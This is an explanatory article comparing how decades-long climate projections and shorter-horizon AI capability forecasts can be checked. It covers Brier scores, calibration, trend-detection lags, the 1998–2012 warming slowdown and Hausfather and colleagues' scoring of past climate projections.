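# Slow and Fast Feedback in Forecasting: Decades-Long Climate Projections and Months-Long AI Forecasts

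## Climate projections, AI forecasts and how forecasts are scored

Climate scientists and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters both make claims about the middle of this century, but AI forecasters learn much sooner whether their earlier claims were right. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published a projection of global warming in 1988, and scientists had to wait thirty years to check its value for 2018. AI forecasters can check a prediction of next year's top score on an AI test within about a year.

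A forecast's lead time is the time between when it is issued and the date it is about. Climate projections from the 1970s to the 1990s can now be checked at lead times of decades, but there are few of them. AI forecasts can be checked much more often, though mostly at lead times of months or a few years, and they all come from one phase of the technology. Whether climate projections or AI forecasts give better grounds for confidence about 2050 depends partly on what counts as being right, and the two fields make different kinds of claims.

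### What a climate projection is

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate system to a scenario. A scenario is an assumed future path of greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles, many of which cool the planet) and land use. The IPCC reserves "climate prediction" for an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from its present state over the coming seasons or years. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, treat a projection as a prediction conditional on a forcing scenario.

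Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases, aerosols and similar influences cause in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. To make a projection, researchers choose a path of emissions or concentrations, convert it into forcing, and feed the forcing into a climate model. The model may be a few equations for the planet's energy budget or a three-dimensional simulation of air and ocean. Both kinds calculate global mean surface temperature, the average over all land and sea, among other outputs. Hausfather and colleagues used this temperature to evaluate old models because its observational record is among the longest and most accurate, and because it is the output most commonly available for early models.

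Weather forecasts fail within weeks because the climate system is chaotic. Tiny differences in its starting state soon grow into large ones, which makes the state on a given day unpredictable. The system's statistics can still be projected to 2050 if something outside it, such as the amount of carbon dioxide, pushes them in a known direction.

A climate projection is conditional on the forcing it assumes. Suppose a model produces 1.8 °C of warming for every 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, and its builders assume that forcing will rise by 1 watt per square metre. They project about 0.5 °C of warming. If forcing rises by only 0.8 watts per square metre, the same model gives about 0.4 °C. The original projection was too high only because its builders overestimated the forcing.

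Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. That is fair when testing the physics, but less helpful for predicting how warm 2050 will be, which also requires forecasting emissions.

### What an AI forecast is

An AI forecast is usually unconditional. It is a number or a probability for what will happen, so the forecaster has to allow for the different ways chip supply, regulation and investment could turn out.

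The simplest kind of AI forecast concerns a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A typical forecast might give a 60% chance that the best AI system will solve at least 80% of the problems on a particular mathematics benchmark by the end of next year. When that date comes, someone looks up the best score to see whether it reached 80%.

A second kind concerns the task time horizon, a measure of capability from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The task time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a stated success rate, often 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model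 itself may take minutes or all day. The same model has a shorter horizon at an 80% success rate, so a forecast has to state the rate. METR also tracks how quickly the horizon doubles across model generations.

Near-term and distant questions appear in the same surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round in which panellists forecast both near-term progress on METR's measure and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual work. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people who had top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

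Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to score than forecasts of benchmark results. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using a definition from the forecasting website Metaculus. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict in one respect, because it includes robotics, and too loose in another, because an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote office jobs. In 2048, people could easily disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

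*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Few companies will ever face that choice, so a judge would have to infer what the company would choose. The model behind the update uses METR's task time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need. This forecast is structured more like a climate projection than a survey answer, because its output depends on assumed inputs and an assumed relation between them. Testing it therefore requires checking both the inputs and the relation.

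### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and skill

Meteorologists have been checking forecasts the longest, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The definitions below broadly follow the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather and climate researchers.

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a 70% probability, about 70% occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Skill is accuracy relative to a simple baseline, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues".

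A forecast can easily be accurate or well calibrated without having skill. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always accurate, but it has no skill, because anyone who copied yesterday's weather would do as well. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises, describes an even less informative forecaster, who says "50% heads" before every toss of a fair coin and will look very well calibrated.

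### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy for probabilities comes from the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters there could improve their marks by "playing the system", reporting something other than what they believed, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave them no reason to. For a yes-or-no event, his score in its modern form is

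$$(f - x)^2$$

where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaging over all the forecasts gives the Brier score, and lower is better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, work through the case of a forecaster who says 90%. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

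Honesty pays under this rule, and the reason is short. If a forecaster really believes the chance is *p* but reports *f*, the score she expects is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when she reports the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and a worse 0.30 if she reports 100%.

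The average score also splits into parts. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that the forecaster said *f<sub>k</sub>* on *n<sub>k</sub>* occasions out of *N*, and let *x̄<sub>k</sub>* be the share of those events that happened. Write *x̄* for the base rate, the share that happened overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{x}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

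Calibration error is the squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened, so 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points and 0.04 to a gap of 20. Uncertainty belongs to the questions and is the same for everybody who answers them. Discrimination is how far the groups differ from the base rate, and it lowers the score. Tetlock and colleagues call this last term "resolution", a word that forecasters also use for settling a question, so "discrimination" is less confusing. (The term counts any separation, even a backwards one. A forecaster who says 10% before every event that happens and 90% before every event that does not gets full marks on it and a dreadful calibration error.)

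Suppose four forecasters each give probabilities for the same 100 events, 30 of which happen. The first says 30% for every event. The second says 60% for 40 of the events, 24 of which happen, and 10% for the other 60, 6 of which happen. The third sorts the events into the same two groups but says 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. The fourth says 0% for every event.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
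|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rate, 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Same groups, says 100% or 0% | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Always says 0% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular question. The third knows as much as the second but still scores worse than the first, because overconfidence hurts the third forecaster's score more than knowledge helps it.

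In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and they scored the answers in 2022. Specialists in proliferation averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. Calibration error was almost the same, at 0.002 and 0.003, so calibration alone would not have shown the specialists' advantage. Nearly all of it came from better discrimination (0.046 against 0.023), meaning they were better at distinguishing countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers from those that would not. The groups were small, with 4 specialists among 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997.

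### Skill and the choice of baseline

Even a Brier score as low as 0.034 means little without a baseline for comparison, because low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 questions about nuclear status (12%) ended in a change. Answering "no change" to every question would score about 0.12, and giving a 12% chance of change every time would score about 0.105.

The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

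$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1. A score of 0 means the forecast did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. In an example from Brier's paper, ten forecasts of rain had a Brier score of 0.19, while stating the base rate of 30% each time would have scored 0.42. The skill score of those ten forecasts against the base rate was therefore about 0.55. Brier's original scale runs from 0 to 2, so modern Brier scores are half as large, but the skill score is the same.

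Brier pointed out that a working forecaster does not know the base rate of rain in advance and has to estimate it from past records. Tetlock and colleagues likewise note that their base-rate baseline uses knowledge no one had in 1988, which makes it hard to beat.

For climate projections, Hausfather and colleagues compare each model's error with the error of assuming no change in temperature. In simplified form, if the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade and a model projected 0.25 °C, the model's error is 0.05 °C and the no-change error is 0.20 °C. The skill score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 0.75. A projection of 0.45 °C would score −0.25, which is worse than assuming no change, even though the model correctly projected warming.

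Comparing such figures with scores for AI forecasts requires care about both the error measure and the baseline. Brier scores use squared errors, and squaring the errors would raise that 0.75 to 0.94 for the same projection, so skill scores based on different error measures are not directly comparable. The baseline matters even more. In the table above, the forecaster who always says 30% has zero skill against the base rate but a skill of 0.30 against "none of these will happen". A "no change" baseline is easy to beat when a quantity is already clearly rising, as AI benchmark scores have been. Extending the recent trend is a fairer test there, and Open Philanthropy suggests it as a baseline wherever past data exist. In its review, most long-range forecasting exercises allowed no comparison with any baseline, so there is no good way to tell how hard their forecasts were.

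### Why calibration needs many forecasts

A single forecast can be accurate or inaccurate, but judging calibration requires more than one, because calibration compares probabilities with frequencies, and the frequency of one event can only be 0 or 1. If a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, the true chance could have been 70%, but it could also have been 50% or 95%.

Even ten forecasts provide very little evidence about a forecaster's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who says 70% ten times will see five to nine of the events happen about 92% of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, the usual range narrows to between 61 and 79. If a forecaster's "70%" events really happen 60% of the time, a hundred forecasts would reveal the error only about half the time. These calculations are also optimistic because they assume that the outcomes are independent.

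Calibration can be measured only if forecasts state probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence and badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasting exercises often gave no degree of confidence or used words such as "likely". The 1988 climate projection came as three scenarios, with the middle one described as perhaps the most plausible but not given a probability. We can therefore compute the projection's accuracy and skill, but not its calibration.

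The superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Suppose a rival had said 60%. If AGI arrives by then, the 25% forecast scores 0.56 and the rival's scores 0.16, and the rival will have given that outcome 2.4 times the probability. If it does not, the scores are 0.06 and 0.36, and the evidence favours the 25% forecast by a factor of about 1.9. Either outcome would be weak evidence about which forecast was closer, but would not show whether 25% was the right number. A single outcome can conclusively refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Showing that the 25% came from a calibrated source would require a large set of other forecasts with lead times of around 26 years, each with a stated probability and a known outcome, and some reason to think that the arrival of AGI belongs in the same set.

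## How long it takes to find out whether a forecast was right

People sometimes learn whether a forecast was right well before the date it names, and sometimes only long afterwards. The verification lag is the time from issuing a forecast until people can use outcomes to distinguish it from a rival forecast. The rival can be another forecaster's number or a baseline such as "nothing changes", and the lag differs for each.

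The most obvious part of the lag is the lead time, the period between the forecast and the date it is about. Usually nobody can check a forecast about 2030 before 2030, although an event that happens early settles the question early. Noise can add to the wait, because a slow trend takes years to stand out from random variation. If the wording was too vague or nobody kept the necessary statistics, nobody can ever judge whether the forecast was right.

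The lag isn't simply the sum of these parts. Noise hardly matters when the question is whether the best AI system will score 80% on some benchmark by next December, and the lag is roughly the lead time. But when the question is how fast the world is warming, nearly all of the lag comes from noise.

### How long a warming trend takes to show

Between the 1970s and the mid-2010s, the world warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade. Individual years are typically about 0.1 °C above or below the trend, partly because of El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and its cool counterpart, La Niña. Five years of warming is therefore no larger than a single year's typical deviation from the trend.

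Suppose a researcher fits a straight line through *n* years of temperatures. The standard error of the slope, roughly how far noise alone would typically tilt the line, is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n^3-n}}\times\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{1-r}}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly noise and *r* is its lag-one autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between one year's noise and the next year's. The first square root shrinks quickly as the record grows. Years far from the middle of the record pin down the slope best, and the squared distances from the middle sum to (*n*³ − *n*)/12. Doubling a record from 10 years to 20 cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds.

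The second square root widens the error, because warm years tend to follow warm years. With *r* = 0.5, thirty yearly temperatures carry only as much information as ten independent ones spread over the same thirty years.

With noise of 0.1 °C and *r* = 0.5, the standard error is 0.19 °C per decade after 10 years, 0.07 after 20 and 0.04 after 30. By the usual rule of thumb, two rates are considered different when they are at least two standard errors apart, so ten years of data are not enough to distinguish warming of 0.2 °C per decade from no warming.

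Published values support the figure for noise but suggest that an autocorrelation of 0.5 is too high. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) fitted trends to four global temperature records. For 1970 to 2023 it estimated noise of 0.092 to 0.097 °C and autocorrelation of 0.09 to 0.19, though autocorrelation was stronger in the earlier part of the record. With *r* = 0.15, the ten-year standard error falls to 0.13 °C per decade, which is still too large to tell a trend of 0.2 °C per decade from zero. The longer waits shorten by about a quarter.

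| Rates to tell apart (°C per decade) | Years needed if *r* = 0.5 | Years needed if *r* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 25 | 19 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 39 | 30 |

These waits are on the short side. If two rates are exactly two standard errors apart, the test picks up the difference only about half the time. For a four-in-five chance of telling 0.2 from 0.3, a researcher would need about 24 years of data where the table says 19. Short records also give poor estimates of the noise itself. Li, Thompson and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, include a correction for this, which raises the ten-year standard error at *r* = 0.5 from 0.19 to about 0.27. At *r* = 0.15 it makes little difference. (The "lead time" in their title is the length of record needed.)

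Li and colleagues also estimate that, when autocorrelation is negligible, the wait is roughly proportional to the ratio of noise to trend, raised to the power of two-thirds. Replacing the trend with the gap between two projected trends gives the time needed to tell them apart, so halving the gap lengthens the wait by about 60%. Observations can show within 12 years that a projection is badly wrong, but they may not distinguish between two decent projections for 30 years.

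Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, reached a similar answer with a different method. They compared every overlapping trend of 10 to 32 years in satellite measurements of lower-atmosphere temperature since 1979 with the trends that climate models produce when nothing outside the climate system is changing. The warming signal was about as large as the noise over ten years and more than 3.9 times as large over 32 years. They concluded that identifying the human influence takes a record of at least 17 years. This is somewhat longer than the 12 years in the table, but temperatures in the lower atmosphere swing more with El Niño than those at the surface do.

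The same satellite record was much less useful for checking whether the models warmed at the right rate. Averaged over all those trend lengths, the models warmed 35% to 55% faster than the satellites recorded, depending on the dataset. Yet even the 32-year observed trends were not statistically unusual among the model runs with rising greenhouse gases, partly because warming rates varied so much between models. Three decades of data were more than enough to rule out "no warming", but not to determine whether the models' average rate was too high.

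Local projections usually take longer to check than global ones because local weather is noisier. Li and colleagues used 30 runs of one climate model starting in 1970 to calculate that the winter warming trend near London would take 41 years to become statistically significant.

Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, mapped the first year in which the local warming signal exceeds year-to-year variability by a chosen factor, such as one or two. This isn't quite the same as detecting a trend. They were concerned with adaptation, since crops and cities already cope with the usual range of local weather. In the median model, warming relative to 1986–2005 reached twice the normal variability before 2030 in many tropical regions, but only after 2060 in many places outside the tropics. In the three regions they examined closely, the models disagreed about the date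 by at least 30 years and in some cases by 60, so planners there can't say with much confidence how long they will have to wait for the warming to stand out.

Hausfather and colleagues had the same problem when they scored old projections against data up to 2017. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data was too little to draw many useful conclusions from.

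### The warming slowdown of 1998 to 2012

After 1998, global warming seemed to stall. The IPCC's 2013 assessment put the trend for 1998–2012 at 0.05 °C per decade, less than half the rate since 1951. Some commentators said warming had stopped. Many researchers wrote about a "hiatus" and looked for its causes, often in the Pacific Ocean. A lasting slowdown would have been evidence against climate models, which had projected about 0.2 °C per decade.

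Over 15 years, with the published values for noise, the standard error of the trend is about 0.07. The observed trend of 0.05 was therefore a little over two standard errors below 0.2. This shortfall looks more significant than it is, because 1998 was one of the strongest El Niño years on record, and starting a trend line in an unusually hot year tilts it downwards. Anyone who searches fifty years of data for the flattest stretch will find something fairly flat, so the test has to allow for the search.

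Beaulieu and colleagues show how much this matters, using the opposite claim that warming sped up after 2012. In one of the main temperature records, the rate for 2013–2023 was 53% higher than the rate before, a difference of 1.5 standard errors. The threshold for statistical significance is about 2.0 standard errors if researchers fix the date in advance, and 3.1 if they search over possible dates.

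Later data did not support the idea of a pause in warming. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a temperature record in most datasets. In *Global temperature evolution* (2017), Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill found the data fully consistent with steady warming since the 1970s plus noise. Beaulieu and colleagues report that studies using methods designed to detect changes in the warming rate found none around 1998, and that the evidence for a slowdown "lacked a sound statistical basis".

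Some of this was knowable at the time, because Santer and colleagues had reported in 2011 that the small ten-year temperature trends after 1998 were not unusual. In one satellite dataset, ten-year trends had ranged from −0.05 to 0.44 °C per decade, while every 20-year trend lay between 0.15 and 0.25. More than 10% of the ten-year trends in model runs with rising greenhouse gases were smaller than those observed after 1998.

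Temperatures did rise relatively slowly in the 2000s, but not exceptionally so given the noise, according to a scientist quoted in 2017 by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. It was reasonable to ask what had kept those years cool, but it was a mistake to judge the long-run rate of warming from fifteen years picked after the fact.

Scientists are now having a similar argument about whether warming has sped up. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, reports on an analysis by Foster and Rahmstorf, who in 2017 had rejected both a slowdown and an acceleration. They used past data to estimate the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, then subtracted these effects from five temperature records. In the adjusted records, the warming rate rose from about 0.2 °C per decade until the mid-2010s to between 0.34 and 0.42 °C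 per decade since, an acceleration that was significant with more than 98% confidence. In the unadjusted records, confidence in an acceleration didn't reach 95%.

Researchers can legitimately shorten the lag by removing known sources of noise. Halving the noise would let them tell 0.2 from 0.3 in about 12 years instead of 19. But the result then depends on how they adjust the data. Hausfather told Tandon that removing El Niño is "more of an art than a science", and he doubts that the underlying rate is as high as 0.35. Beaulieu found the agreement among the five records reassuring but said that the acceleration may prove temporary. Robert Lund, one of her co-authors on the 2024 paper, objects in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* that the analysis ignores the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. A few more years of data should help, as they did with the slowdown.

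### Forecasts that nobody can judge

Noise delays finding out whether a forecast was right, but a badly worded question can make it impossible. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed long-range forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy in 2019. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, and gave seven reasons.

Vague wording made some forecasts hard to judge even after their dates had passed. A forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess counts, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but if "high-IQ" means generally intelligent, it failed.

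Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the right statistics don't exist. In 1967 someone forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000. Researchers commissioned by Open Philanthropy found two sources for the true figure, but the two disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also had little incentive to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them, and few exercises had forecasters compete on the same questions. His other reasons included missing probabilities and baselines. When one method seemed to beat another, the studies usually weren't designed to show why. It is also unclear how far the results apply to today's forecasters, who ask different questions and are often trained in calibration.

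Climate projections avoid most of the trouble with wording and records. The same collection of old forecasts includes a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, and anyone can look it up. Several research groups maintain global temperature records, so a 1970s projection of global temperature is still easy to judge.

Forecasts of inventions are harder to check. In *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts later rated each forecast on a five-point scale (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). By the panel's average ratings, about 45% had come true. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four highest-rated forecasts, and two of the four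 lowest-rated were about human hibernation. The experts differed greatly on how many of the innovations had happened, and they agreed least about ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each item, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have rated the main list higher. If they meant 90% for every item, their Brier score was about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. Muehlhauser considers more charitable readings of the text but thinks they were hugely overconfident. This is only one list from one pair of authors, and no one polled other experts on the same items in 1967. Still, it is among the few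 long-range technology forecasts with both a stated confidence and a known result.

### Short and long lags in both fields

Neither field has a single verification lag. Climate scientists and AI forecasters both ask some questions that resolve quickly and others that take decades.

| | Months to a few years | Decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate** | Next season's rainfall; the hottest of the next five years | The long-run rate of global warming; warming of London winters |
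| **AI** | Next year's best score on a benchmark | Machines able to do all human work by 1985; AGI by 2048 |

Forecasting centres issue seasonal climate forecasts throughout the year and can score them within months. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, publishes a yearly update with forecasts for the next one to five years. In May 2023 it gave a 66% chance that at least one year from 2023 to 2027 would be more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. The year 2024 was that warm, so the outcome was known within two years, with three years of the forecast period left.

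These near-term forecasts build up a record the same way AI benchmark forecasts do. But in the IPCC's terms they are predictions rather than projections, and they depend much less on future emissions.

AI also has decades-old forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His wording was broad, but on any reasonable reading the forecast had proved wrong by 1985.

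Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Every prediction whose date had already passed was wrong, and the experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

The predictions that had come due by 2012 were a biased sample, though, because someone who had predicted 2045 could not yet have been proved wrong. The missed dates are good evidence that the people who chose them were too optimistic, but they provide very little evidence about the people who expected a longer wait.

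Narrower milestones are more informative because they can be reached earlier or later than forecast. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 such milestones, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker was around 2022, but robots could not do this by then. The median for writing a high-school history essay that would get a good grade was 2026. Chatbots could produce respectable essays by 2023, but the essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors, so it is debatable whether they had met the milestone.

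The researchers expected AI to take much longer to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Their median forecast was around 2050. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself, a year after the competition and with a lot of computing time. If the result stands, AI reached this level about 25 years before the median forecast.

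An early arrival doesn't prove a median wrong, because a median leaves half the probability for earlier dates. It does show that the time it takes to check a forecast can depend on which way the forecast errs. Forecasters who put a milestone too late may find out as soon as it happens, but those who put it too early have to wait for their own date to pass. The superforecasters who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 could see that question settled at any time if AGI arrives, but will otherwise have to wait until 2048.

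## How climate projections from 1970 to 2007 turned out

By 2017 the oldest modern projections of global warming were 47 years old, and the warming trend was easy to distinguish from the noise. Researchers had already checked some of these projections individually, but Hausfather and colleagues were the first to review them all together.

### How Hausfather and colleagues scored the projections

The researchers searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a projection of global temperature and the carbon dioxide concentrations it was based on. They found 11 papers containing 14 projections, the first from 1970 and the last from 1993. Adding the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports, published between 1990 and 2001, brought the total to 17. They scored the projection from the IPCC's 2007 report separately.

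They scored each projection only on the years after its publication, up to 2017 or the year it ended. This meant that a projection couldn't score well just because modellers had adjusted the model, deliberately or not, to match a past they already knew.

The first test compares the projected rate of warming with the observed rate. A projection counts as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates includes zero.

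A model with perfect physics would fail this test if its builders had guessed future emissions badly. In eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing grew significantly faster or slower than the real forcing. Hausfather and colleagues therefore added a second test, which compares the warming per unit of forcing:

$$\text{implied TCR} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature, Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human causes over the same years, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. TCR, the transient climate response, is the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. If the world warms by 0.2 °C per decade while forcing rises by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade, the implied TCR is 1.85 °C.

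The formula assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which is reasonable when forcing rises steadily. It also requires knowing how much forcing actually changed. Nobody has measured this directly, and the cooling from aerosols is especially uncertain, so the team used 1,000 estimates of past forcing.

The models calculate air temperature everywhere, while the observational records use water temperature over the oceans, which has risen more slowly. This mismatch, which the team could not remove, makes the models' projected warming look about 7% too high.

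### Results of the two tests

On the first test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four projected too much warming and three too little. On the second test, 14 of the 17 were consistent. Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

The table shows the skill scores that Hausfather and colleagues gave nine of the projections, against a baseline of no change in temperature. The last two columns give the uncertainty ranges.

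| Projection | Years scored | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing | Range, over time | Range, per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.69 to 0.99 | −0.26 to 0.90 |
| Rasool and Schneider 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| Broecker 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.31 to 0.97 |
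| Hansen 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.77 | 0.41 to 0.98 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.48 to 0.89 | −0.46 to 0.84 |
| IPCC 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
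| IPCC 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.15 to 0.98 | −0.13 to 0.98 |

Correcting for forcing raised the number of projections that passed, but average skill was 0.69 on both tests because declines in other projections' scores offset the large gains for Hansen's Scenarios A and B and the IPCC's 1990 projection.

One of those losses comes from a weakness in the test. Scenario C used the same model as Scenarios A and B but assumed forcing would stop rising after 2000. The surface keeps warming for a while after forcing levels off, because the oceans take time to adjust, so dividing the warming by the forcing makes the model look too sensitive. Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, acknowledges in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that this correction "does not work well" for Scenario C.

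The 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider failed both tests because its physics was wrong. It produced far too little warming, mainly because it left out how the stratosphere adjusts to extra carbon dioxide and how water vapour absorbs sunlight. Schneider pointed out the problem in 1975, and a new calculation he published with Thompson in 1981 did much better.

A projection can fairly easily be consistent with observations when the uncertainty is wide. Manabe's 1970 projection passed the second test with a skill of 0.51 and a range of −0.11 to 0.94, so it could have been nearly perfect or worse than assuming that warming is unrelated to forcing. With ranges this wide, projections that disagree with one another can all pass. In 2008, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. complained that people were defending Hansen's projection and four successive IPCC projections as correct even though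 they disagreed.

McKitrick (2020), an economist who often criticises climate models, called the study by Hausfather and colleagues valuable but disputed its regression methods. He also pointed out that the IPCC had overestimated carbon dioxide emissions. Hausfather and colleagues report that most of the projections overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

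The "no change" baseline was reasonable in the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades and extending the trend would have given an even worse forecast. By 1990 the baseline was much easier to beat. Extending the warming since the 1970s, at a little under 0.2 °C per decade, would probably have come closer to the 2017 temperature than the IPCC's projection or Hansen's Scenario B. This required choosing the right starting point, because a line through the whole century would have given a much lower rate. The 1970s projections are therefore stronger evidence for the physics than later ones with the same skill scores.

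### Hansen's 1988 projection

Hansen's projection is the best known of the 17 because he presented it to the US Senate in 1988. Scenario B, which he thought was perhaps the most plausible of his three scenarios, overestimated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing.

Hansen was close on carbon dioxide. Most of the excess forcing came from methane and halocarbons, which include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, and methane also grew more slowly than he assumed.

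In the published figures, the model warmed 1.54 times as much as the world did, on 1.27 times the forcing, so its warming per unit of forcing was 1.54/1.27, or about 1.21 times the observed value. That 21% error gives the skill score of 0.79 in the table. By this rough split, a little over half of the overshoot came from assuming too much forcing, and the rest came from a model that was probably too sensitive. The projection is consistent under the second test because uncertainty about the real forcing is large enough to cover the 21% error.

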